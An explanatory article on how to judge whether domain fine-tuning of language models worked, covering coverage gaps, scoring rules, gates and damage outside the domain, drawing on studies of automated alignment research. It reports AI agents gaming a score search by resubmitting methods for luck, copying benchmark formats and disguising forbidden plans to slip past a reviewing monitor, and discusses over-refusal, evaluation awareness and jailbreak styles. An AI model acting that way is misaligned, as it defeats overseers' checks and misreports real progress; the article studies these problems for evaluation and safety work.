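# How to tell whether fine-tuning worked in a domain, and what the tests leave out

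## What it takes to say that fine-tuning worked

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen body of data or rewards to change how it behaves. Developers use it when a general-purpose model is nearly good enough but they want it to do one thing better, such as answering medical questions, summarising legal documents or telling the truth when a user would prefer flattery. The domain is the range of situations in which they want the changed behaviour to appear. To test whether the training succeeded, developers compare the model's scores before and after it on an evaluation set, which is a collection of test items with a scoring rule. An evaluation set may hold a few hundred or a few thousand items, while the domain is usually open-ended. Concluding from the scores that fine-tuning worked across the domain therefore takes an argument, and which argument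 depends on what "it worked" means.

### Training, tests and judges

Fine-tuning has three common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

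The choice of fine-tuning method tends to depend on the fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise fine-tuning methods against ten faults in small open models. Against flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on non-flattering answers that it had produced itself. Against power seeking, 95% used preference pairs, mostly with DPO. In an example from Microsoft, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3-14B, an open model, to summarise financial reports. A second model, GPT-5, graded each summary from 1 to 5.

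GPT-5 serves there as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key, but free-form answers need a judge unless the developer can pay people to read them all. In the financial experiment, the judge's average score rose from 3.21 before training to 3.77 after training on ordinary data, measured on 256 reports held out from training. The same judge had also supplied the reward, so if GPT-5 misses a fault in a summary, the reward does not penalize it and the test score does not reflect it.

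Developers also use evaluation sets for different purposes. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation set that many developers share. A scored benchmark is one whose results are used to choose or improve the training method (Chen and colleagues call theirs "hill-climbing" benchmarks). A held-out benchmark is used neither for training nor for choosing the method. Chen and colleagues gave their agents three to five scored benchmarks for each fault and kept one more that the agents never saw. A benchmark is no longer held out once its score is used to choose a method. When Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for further trials, they stopped counting that score as the final test of the chosen method. They relied instead on a behavioural audit, in which a second model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test.

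### Three things "it worked" can mean

In an invented example, a hospital fine-tunes a model to answer its doctors' medical questions and tests it on the same 1,000 questions before and after. The score rises from 70% to 95%. Ten of the questions concern the heart, and all ten are about high blood pressure. The test has no questions about chest pain, irregular rhythms or heart failure, although these make up a fifth of what the doctors will ask. A list of the test's topics would still include the heart. The example is based on a concern raised by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who describe a medical assistant that does well on general clinical questions but misleads clinicians because it fails on cardiology.

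The hospital may mean only that the score on the tests rose. This claim needs the least evidence. The tests must use the same questions, prompts and scoring rule before and after fine-tuning, and include enough questions that chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Or the hospital may mean that the model now behaves better across the domain. The evidence for this has to come from situations that represent the rest of what doctors ask, which more runs of the same test cannot provide. Some of these situations must be out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from those used in training. A held-out benchmark helps to the extent that its questions differ from the scored ones.

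The hospital may also mean that nothing important got worse elsewhere. Checking this requires tests outside the domain, such as whether the model can still add up a fluid balance or write a discharge letter in Spanish. Someone has to decide which abilities are important and test them, and finding no decline tells us only about the abilities tested. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that left the model clearly worse than it started in mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction-following. They concede that the remaining methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

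Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) includes tests that bear on all three claims. MedGemma is a version of Google's general model Gemma 3 with extra medical training, and the smaller of the two main models has 4 billion weights. That model scored 64.4% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, compared with 50.7% for the Gemma model of the same size. Google had used MedQA's training portion to train MedGemma. It had used no data from MedXpertQA, a harder set, on which the text score rose from 11.6% to 14.2%. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because both small models do badly on MedXpertQA, but a 2.6-point gain supports a claim about medicine in general much less than a 13.7-point gain would have. Google reports only minor decreases on three general benchmarks.

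In the same report, Google writes that MedGemma did better than the matching Gemma model across all the text-only biomedical tasks. But in the detailed results, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on college biology, one of those tasks, fell from 77.8% to 70.8%. Chance may account for part of the drop, but someone who read only the summary would not know about it.

### Coverage and the unknown remainder

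Coverage is the share of the domain that the evaluation set represents, weighted by how often or how gravely each part matters. A part of the domain that no item represents is a coverage gap. Write *c* for coverage, *s* for the model's success rate in the covered part and *u* for its success rate in the rest. Then

overall success = *c*·*s* + (1 − *c*)·*u*

This is true by definition, as long as the same weights apply throughout. The test estimates *s* if it includes the covered situations roughly in proportion to how much they matter. It does not measure *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall success lies between *c*·*s* and *c*·*s* + (1 − *c*).

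For the hospital, *c* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.95. The covered part contributes 76 percentage points and the missing heart cases contribute between 0 and 20, so the model's true success rate is between 76% and 96%. The test score of 95% is almost at the top of that range. It equals the true rate only if the model does as well on the missing heart cases as on everything else.

The gain from training is even less certain, because *u* is unknown both before and after training. The overall gain equals *c* times the change in *s*, plus (1 − *c*) times the change in *u*. The rise in *s* from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 20 points overall. The change in *u* can add or subtract up to 20 points, so the overall gain could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. Each row below is consistent with the same test result.

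| Success on the missing heart cases, before → after | Overall success, before → after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% → 0% | 76% → 76% | 0 points |
| 70% → 50% | 70% → 86% | 16 points |
| 70% → 70% | 70% → 90% | 20 points |
| 70% → 95% | 70% → 95% | 25 points |
| 0% → 100% | 56% → 96% | 40 points |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic. The middle rows are more realistic, and the difference between them matters to a heart patient. In the second row, the overall figure improves by 16 points even though the advice on chest pain gets worse. If the hospital knew that the model had started at 70% on the missing cases, the range of possible gains would narrow to between 6 and 26 points, but a hospital that had the questions to find that out would presumably ask them again after training.

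Weighting the questions can affect the result more than any of this. Heart cases may be a fifth of the questions but account for a much larger share of the deaths that wrong answers could cause. Suppose the hospital weights by gravity and the missing cases come to half of the total. With coverage *c* at 0.5, the same test scores are consistent with an overall success rate between 47.5% and 97.5%, and with a change from training between a loss of 37.5 points and a gain of 62.5. The hospital can therefore no longer say, as it could at a coverage of 0.8, that training had not made matters worse on balance.

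Sometimes *u* simply follows *s*. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on questions from one medical specialty at a time and then tested it on six. Training on neurology alone raised its cardiology accuracy from 64.0% to 69.9%. Training on cardiology itself raised it to 69.3%, but the test had only 80 cardiology questions, so the difference between those two results is too small to be meaningful. Training on any of the six specialties raised the cardiology score. The researchers' explanation is that such training mostly shifts the model towards medical material in general and adds little knowledge of the particular specialty. If that is right, an untested specialty will often improve along with the tested ones.

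A more recent release, by contrast, improved on some medical tests and got worse on others. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares the new 4-billion-parameter model with its predecessor. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1% on MedQA and from 67.6% to 89.6% on questions about electronic health records. It fell from 73.4% to 67.6% on PubMedQA, a set of questions built from biomedical abstracts, and the score on SLAKE, which asks about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. The report's abstract mentions both rises but neither fall. Google also revised its test prompts between the versions and warns that prompt changes sometimes moved scores significantly, so training may not fully explain any of these differences. Still, a developer who tested only with MedQA would have seen a gain of nearly five points and missed the losses on PubMedQA and SLAKE.

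### Why a longer test does not help

Drawing more questions from the same source reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help with cases that the source leaves out. Suppose the hospital draws 100,000 questions from the source of its first 1,000. The sampling error on *s* shrinks to a tenth of what it was. But the larger set's roughly 1,000 heart questions are all about high blood pressure, so the range that the missing cases leave open is still 20 points wide. The hospital would learn more about *u* from fifty questions about chest pain and heart failure than from the extra 99,000.

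Statistical language can hide this. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). The distinction is useful, and generalized accuracy rightly has wider error bars. But if the source of the questions never yields a case of heart failure, the universe of "similar" questions has none either, and even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy is only an estimate of *s*.

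### Why nobody can simply look up *c*

To calculate coverage, the hospital would need a list of everything in the domain and a weight for every entry. Medicine has better lists than most fields, and developers have methods for drawing up others, but these lists cover only part of what is needed. Yan and colleagues sorted existing exam questions among the 55 medical specialties that the European Union recognises. They kept the 15 specialties with more than 500 questions each, which held about 70% of the material, and they acknowledge that this excluded relevant specialties with fewer questions. Cardiology was the largest of the 15, so the shortage of heart cases assumed in the hospital example isn't generally true of medical tests. The share of heart questions varies a good deal by source. In a sample of 1,000 PubMedQA questions that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had deliberately enriched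 with the topics under study, about 6% matched their list of heart terms.

Each specialty also includes many different tasks. *CardioBench* (2026) covers heart care alone, with 2,263 items in 13 sets that include diagnosis, risk assessment, emergency care, communication and ethics. The scores of the seven language models that its developers tested depended heavily on the task. If each of the 55 specialties had 13 such tasks, there would be 715 combinations, and the hospital's 1,000 questions would average fewer than two for each, even before they were divided by the patient's age or other illnesses.

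The list also depends on who draws it up. In testing, content validity is how fully a test's items represent what it claims to measure. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool to examine it across some 70,000 benchmark items. An LLM judge found 87% of the retrieved items relevant for writing functions in the programming language Python, and 10% for the language Go. Diddee and colleagues point out that how serious this gap is depends on the developer, because one may think of coding ability mainly as Python and another mainly as Go. Similarly, a children's ward and a heart clinic could each weight the domain by their own patients and get very different values of *c* from the hospital's 1,000 questions, without either having made a mistake.

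So *c* is an estimate, and usually a rough one. If the hospital can show only that its tests cover between 60% and 80% of the domain, a score of 95% is compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 57% to 97%.

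## Using a broad set of tests to guide narrow training

A developer who can't calculate coverage can still pick several varied tests and revise the training until the model improves on all of them. A model may improve on one test through a shortcut, such as a habit that happens to suit that test's wording. The same shortcut is less likely to work on tests with different authors, formats and scoring methods, so improvement on every test is better evidence that the behaviour itself has changed.

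*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is another version of the August 2026 paper introduced above. It reports how well this approach worked on ten faults in small open models. They also tried the approach with only one test as the target, which shows what the variety of tests contributes.

### The loop, step by step

The study uses gate tests as well as scored and held-out benchmarks. A gate can disqualify a fine-tuned model but can't add to its score.

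The loop starts with choosing several scored benchmarks for each fault. For jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into helping with something harmful, one benchmark adds a string of adversarial text to the request, another wraps it in a role-played persona and another rewords it. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its items and 25 of the model's answers to check that the answer key was right and that bad answers came from the fault rather than a misunderstood question. Each benchmark also had to differ from the others for that fault in its subject, scorer, method of producing items or kind of interaction. They left out benchmarks on which the model scored above 90%, because there was little left to gain, and those on which it scored below 5%, because it might lack the ability. The benchmarks they kept averaged around 200 items.

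For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature and wrote training programs, each limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and the model's starting score on each, but they never saw a test item. They were not allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from a larger model, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

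A separate program then scored the fine-tuned model and applied the capability gate, a pass-or-fail check on mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. The gate catches only large drops in these abilities. The agents posted each result to a shared leaderboard, read one another's code and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores levelled off. For most faults, they tried between 150 and 220 methods.

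After the search ended, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark, which had to come from a different source or use new scenarios but still test the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and fixing one may not fix the other. The deception benchmarks test lying under pressure, so success on the held-out benchmark is evidence only about new cases of that. The designers deliberately left lying on instruction untested.

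### How the scores combine

Benchmarks start from different scores, so a rise of ten points means more on some than on others. Chen and colleagues convert each result into headroom closed, the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training removes ("untrained" here means before the fine-tuning in question):

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

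A value of 1 means the model reached a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative value means it got worse. The combined score is the geometric mean of the *n* benchmark values, which is the *n*th root of their product. If any benchmark stays at or falls below its starting level, the combined score is zero.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example now has three tests of 200 items each, one of exam questions, one of case notes and one of conversations with patients. The table compares two ways of training the model. Each cell gives the score after training and, in brackets, the headroom closed.

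| | Exam questions (70% before) | Case notes (50% before) | Conversations (60% before) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 97% (90%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (0%) | 57% | 0% |
| Method B | 82% (40%) | 70% (40%) | 76% (40%) | 40% | 40% |
| Method A with one more correct conversation | 97% (90%) | 90% (80%) | 60.5% (1.25%) | 57% | 21% |

Method A ranks higher by arithmetic mean, even though it does not improve conversations with patients, while method B ranks higher by geometric mean. Agents trying to raise the arithmetic mean can keep working on the easiest test, but to raise the geometric mean they have to work on the one that lags.

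The last row shows a drawback of this rule. One extra correct answer out of 200 raises method A's combined score from 0% to 21%, because the geometric mean rises steeply near zero. When one benchmark has barely moved, much of the combined score can depend on luck.

The flattery experiments show the effect of this rule. In one variant, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to plain supervised fine-tuning on public data. The best method closed 41.0% of the headroom on a test of whether the model's feedback on a piece of work bends to please the user, but only 1.5% on a test built from accounts of personal conflicts. Its combined score over three tests was 6.0%, whereas an arithmetic mean would have been at least 14%. With no restriction on the training method, the best combined score was 26.4%, with 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on personal conflicts. Those figures imply only about 8% on the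 third test, which covers one of the most familiar forms of flattery, changing answers to match a user's stated belief.

The rule also gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how often the situation it tests comes up or how much harm a failure would do. A fault that no benchmark tests for can't lower the score. The geometric mean encourages even progress across the tests the developer chose, so it helps with coverage only to the extent that those tests were well chosen.

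### What the study found

All ten faults improved on the scored benchmarks, but by very different amounts. The table shows the combined headroom closed by the best method that passed the gate, and the kind of test that Chen and colleagues held out.

| Fault | Held-out test | Headroom closed on scored benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal) | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures | 96% |
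| Deception (stating what it knows to be false when pressed) | New incentives to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data it reads) | Tasks in which the model uses tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | An unseen type of jailbreak with a different grader | 67% |
| Social bias | Scenes between two people in new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Cases under a data-protection law left out of the scored set | 57% |
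| Power seeking | Unseen games from a scored benchmark | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source does not support) | Checking summaries against their sources | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Science questions | 39% |
| Flattery | False premises and repeated pushback from the user | 26% |

On the held-out benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for every fault. Chen and colleagues then picked one of the leading methods for each fault and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. These larger models also improved on the held-out benchmark. The behavioural audits, run with the open-source tool Petri, consisted of conversations of one, three and five turns. The fine-tuned models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

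All ten held-out results improved, which is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the scored benchmarks. The strength of this evidence varies by fault, because some held-out tests are closer to the scored ones than others. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out items came from the same benchmarks as some of the scored items. The held-out test for prompt injection used a new format that required the model to use tools.

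Scoring methods repeatedly also worked much better than proposing them without seeing any scores. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, six human proposals closed 20% of the headroom on average, and the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tries, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

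The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without improving the model. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result, and in ten it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method, and only one, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. These numbers are small, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

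### When there is only one test to aim at

If scoring on varied benchmarks makes the improvement general, training against a single benchmark should make it narrower. Chen and colleagues tested this first on prompt injection. They had a team of agents raise the score on one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and then ran the winning method on the others.

| Benchmark | Role in this experiment | Headroom closed |
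|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Scored | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

Tensor Trust is a collection of attacks from an online game. After fine-tuning, the model did worse on its extraction attacks and hardly changed on its hijacking attacks. In their text, Chen and colleagues mention only these two results on unseen tests and conclude that the model had learned the surface features of one benchmark. Their chart also includes InjecAgent, which tests models that use tools, and there the improvement carried over almost completely. The fair conclusion, stated in the chart's caption, is that training against one benchmark does not *reliably* produce a general improvement.

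A single held-out benchmark is also a small sample of the domain, so passing it can be as misleading as passing a single scored one. InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. A developer who had trained against Open Prompt Injection alone and then checked the winner only on InjecAgent would have seen 71% on the first and 69% on the second, and would have had good reason to think the model was fixed. The problem shows up only on the two Tensor Trust tests.

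In the larger experiment, on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained the same model, Phi-4-mini, but each team was scored on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and trained and scored 453 of them. Every team improved on its own benchmark, with the typical agent's best method closing 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three scores that the team had not been trying to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, with one unseen score rising and two falling.

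Excessive refusal can't fully explain the average near zero. According to the web version of the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the unseen scores is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. A model that had learned to refuse more of everything would improve on harmful requests and get worse on this score, and the two effects would cancel out, hiding a real improvement. But two of the three scores fell, and only one of them can be the check on harmless prompts, so at least one score for resisting jailbreaks must also have fallen.

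Chen and colleagues recommend using as many scored benchmarks as possible, because nobody can tell in advance which single benchmark would produce a general improvement. The advice is sensible, but they only compared one benchmark with three to five, and didn't test whether two would be enough or ten would be better than five. The jailbreak comparison also used separate searches with different numbers of agents, so the number of benchmarks wasn't the only difference.

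### Shortcuts that work on every test

Using a variety of tests does not guard against a shortcut that works on all of them. For example, a model can raise its score on any benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. The jailbreak experiment therefore used a gate to reject models that answered too few harmless prompts. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, when the minimum was 58%, and without the gate such nearly useless models would have ranked highly on the leaderboard.

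Each gate has to anticipate a particular shortcut. In two later runs, Chen and colleagues trained larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, to improve on ten categories of harm at once, and they used a Petri audit of 548 conversations as the score. In addition to the capability gate they had four others:

- One rejected models that produced babble, since a judge finds nothing harmful in text that makes no sense.
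- One rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did.
- One checked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests.
- One rejected any model that got significantly worse in one of the ten categories.

On GLM-4-32B, the refusal gate was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring model of that run reached 48.0 but failed the gate, while the best model to pass every gate reached 21.6. The rejected model was better in nine of the ten categories. More than half of the apparent improvement came only with excessive refusal, at least within the week that the search lasted.

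These runs used a different scoring rule. Under the plain geometric mean, if just one of the ten categories hadn't changed, the whole score would have been zero. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean of the categories that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of categories that improved. They call this fraction coverage, but it doesn't measure how much of the domain the audit represents. The new rule is much more lenient, and would give method A from the hospital example a score of 57% instead of zero. The run needed a separate gate against declines because the rule treats a category that gets worse the same as one that doesn't change.

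A combined score can also hide large differences between categories. The winning GLM model closed 53.7% of the headroom on sexual content but only 9.4% on harmful uplift (practical help with causing harm). Many developers would care more about harmful uplift than about any of the other nine categories, but the rule gives it a tenth of the total weight.

### Whether a higher score means better behaviour in the audit

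Chen and colleagues selected their methods by benchmark score, which is useful only if higher-scoring methods also produce better behaviour outside the benchmarks. To check, they took four methods from different points on the leaderboard for deception and for prompt injection, and ran 100 audit conversations with each. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

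| | Untrained model | Bottom method (1st percentile) | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For both faults, almost all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points over the untrained model, and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the winner was no better than the median method, with a difference well within the margin of error. A method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a positive benchmark score but left the model behaving worse than the untrained model.

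Chen and colleagues treat the flattening as an open question, because four methods for each of two faults are too few to establish the shape of a curve. They offer three possible explanations. The scored benchmarks may be able to induce only so much general improvement, so that further gains on them don't carry over to behavior outside them. The models may be too small, and the training too short, for behavior to improve further. Or the audit score may still be improving, but more and more slowly as the benchmark score rises. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. A developer would need better tests if the first is correct, and a bigger model or longer training if the second is.

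Another of their experiments suggests that the benchmark score misses some differences in behavior. They repeated the search on power seeking and flattery, but trained with a proposed method only if an LLM judge found it sufficiently surprising. On power seeking, the surprising method and the ordinary one both closed 41% of the headroom, but the surprising one behaved far better in the audit at every conversation length. On flattery, the surprising method had the higher benchmark score, 34% against 23%, but behaved worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. Two comparisons don't establish a pattern, but a developer who ranked these methods by benchmark score would have seen no difference on power seeking and, on flattery, picked the method that behaved worse in the audit.

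Low scores on the leaderboard are informative, but differences near the top may not be. A developer with a limited budget would probably learn more by auditing several good methods than by searching for a slightly higher benchmark score.

### When the audit becomes the target

In the experiments on small models, the audit was an independent test because nobody had used it to choose a method. Chen and colleagues gave up that independence when they moved to a much larger model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some initial supervised training that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write and select training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve the checkpoint's score on a Petri audit covering all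 ten faults, and the checkpoint also had to pass checks on refusals, evaluation awareness and declines on any single fault.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the headroom on the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

The 65% comes from the same audit that guided the search, so it does not on its own show that 2,400 examples can nearly replace the full training. After each attempt, Sonnet 5 saw the audit score and revised the data, so it could gradually learn what this audit penalised. Problems that the auditor tends not to ask about or the judge tends to miss would have gone uncorrected without lowering the final score. An audit that invents its own scenarios is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions, because the agent cannot prepare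 for particular items, but the agent can still adapt to the tendencies of the auditor and the judge. An independent check would have needed another test, such as a benchmark that played no part in the search or an audit with a different auditor, judge and set of scenarios.

Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favours the small dataset because Sonnet 5 aimed it at ten faults on one audit, while a released model has to behave well in far more situations. Chen and colleagues similarly caution that the finding doesn't apply directly to overall alignment.

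Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much a good score can show. Chen and colleagues argue that fixing well-understood faults is comparatively safe to automate, because success is measured with an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that people may combine even correct results into an overconfident judgement of safety. Benchmarks help with the first problem if they measure the right thing. They help less with the second, because people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score implies. After an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents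 can optimise without overfitting.

### Starting from a single bad example

The loop so far requires several existing benchmarks for the fault, but often the developer has only a conversation in which the model did something wrong. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that creates training data and tests from one such example. The researchers applied it to flattery, political bias and "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one prompt.

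A3 first describes why the example went wrong, which gives it an initial hypothesis about the kind of question that triggers the fault. It then proposes new hypotheses, each of which changes at most two things about an earlier one. If the first example was a conversation in which a user rejected a correct answer about history, the next hypothesis might move the dispute to medicine, and another might have the user claim to be an expert. For every hypothesis, a tool called Bloom generates 20 questions that should trigger the fault, and A3 adds 20 similar but harmless ones to show whether the model has overcorrected. For flattery, the harmless questions are conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong and it should accept the user's correction. Before proposing more hypotheses, A3 checks how often the model failed on the existing ones, so it can focus on the kinds of question where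 the model fails most often. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each produce 2,000 to 2,400 questions.

A3 then divides the material into about 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for an out-of-distribution test. The training and validation questions come from the same hypotheses, so the validation score measures only whether the model can handle new examples of familiar kinds. The out-of-distribution test uses hypotheses that A3 excludes from training, such as the most complicated ones. If A3 divided individual questions at random instead, the test would include questions very similar to those in training.

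In the final stage, an agent decides how much weight to give each hypothesis, how much general-purpose data to include and which technical settings to use. It fine-tunes the model, looks at the results and tries again, for 30 rounds in the reported experiments. Zhang and colleagues wanted a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on general benchmarks, with as few overcorrections as possible. On nesting jailbreaks, they compared A3 with a simpler method that generated ten times as many prompts as needed and trained on the tenth that produced the worst answers. The model trained this way still failed on 12.7% of the out-of-distribution questions.

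Most of the experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. On A3's own out-of-distribution test for flattery, the fine-tuned model failed on 5.3% of the questions, narrowly missing the target, and overcorrected on 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on benchmarks other researchers had built.

| | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | 38% |
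| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% | 45% |

These are substantial gains on tests that A3 did not write, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed within their margins of error. For nesting jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues report only the results on A3's own questions. They also used A3 to reduce flattery in a second open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement there was much smaller because the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

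The model's failure rate for flattery was 5.3% on A3's test and 42.0% on the external benchmark. The benchmark counts flattery differently from A3's judge, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure a coverage gap. Still, a developer who had only A3's test would conclude that the fault had almost disappeared. A3's out-of-distribution hypotheses are new to the model, but they come from the same agent and the same starting example as the training data. If that agent never thinks of a particular kind of flattery, both the training and the test will omit it.

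## Damage outside the domain

Fine-tuning for one domain changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Unless the developer mixes in other material, nothing in the training data rewards the model for keeping its other abilities and habits. Domain tests can't detect the resulting damage because all their items come from the domain.

### Loss of general ability

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Zhang and colleagues saw a severe case while testing A3, their system for fixing a fault from one bad example. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a random mix of A3's data on flattery, with the same settings they had used for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. MMLU-Pro has hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, so 12% is close to guessing. Qwen had lost half a percentage point on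 the same test after A3 trained it against flattery.

The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary training data to help preserve the model's other skills, but this reduces the share of data that targets the failure. Ordinary data made up 15% of the random mix and 85% of the mix A3's agent chose for Llama, where the failure rate for flattery fell by little more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to include such data in the model's general post-training instead of training a finished model further.

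Smaller losses are easier to overlook. Chen and colleagues reported ten methods, one for each fault, and all ten had passed the capability gate. Scores on MMLU, which tests college-level knowledge, held steady or rose for eight of the methods. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, held steady or rose for seven but fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, fell for all ten. They fell by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Each drop passed the gate because it was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop for all ten methods.

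One of the agents' methods against deception suggests a plausible reason why fine-tuning can harm instruction following. To stop a model from lying under pressure, the method trains it to ignore a sentence attached to the question, such as the offer of a tip for a welcome answer. The simplest way for the model to learn this is to ignore anything attached to a question, including a harmless instruction like "answer in three bullet points". The agent therefore added examples in which the model had to obey a harmless formatting instruction in the same position, but training with the reported deception method still lowered IFEval scores by at least 9.5 points. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would also fit prompt injection and jailbreaks, where the model has to learn to ignore part of a prompt, but it fits privacy and hallucination less well.

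Some of the results that looked strongest came with much worse damage outside the domain. When the agents trained Qwen2.5-72B against ten categories of harm at once, the four models with the highest safety scores all failed the arithmetic check and refused too many harmless requests.

### Overcorrection

A model overcorrects when it applies the new behaviour where it doesn't belong. A model trained to resist jailbreaks, for example, overcorrects when it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). This behaviour still scores well on a test made up only of harmful requests, as the single-benchmark runs showed.

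Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one exposes the problem. Suppose the hospital trains its model not to help anyone poison a patient. One test item asks how to overdose an elderly man on a heart drug without anyone noticing, and its harmless twin asks what signs of overdose a nurse should look for in an elderly man on that drug. With 100 such pairs, the invented results might look like this:

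| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 2 |
| Model A | 90 | 4 |
| Model B | 96 | 58 |

Model B looks better on the harmful requests alone, but the twins show that it has mostly learned to refuse questions about overdoses. Harmless requests for recipes or holiday plans would probably not have revealed this, because they have little in common with the harmful ones. A3 makes its harmless questions by replacing only the harmful part of a harmful question.

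The right kind of twin depends on the fault. For flattery, A3 used valid corrections from the user. A model trained to be politically neutral may start hedging about plain facts, so Zhang and colleagues included factual and apolitical questions that the model should answer directly.

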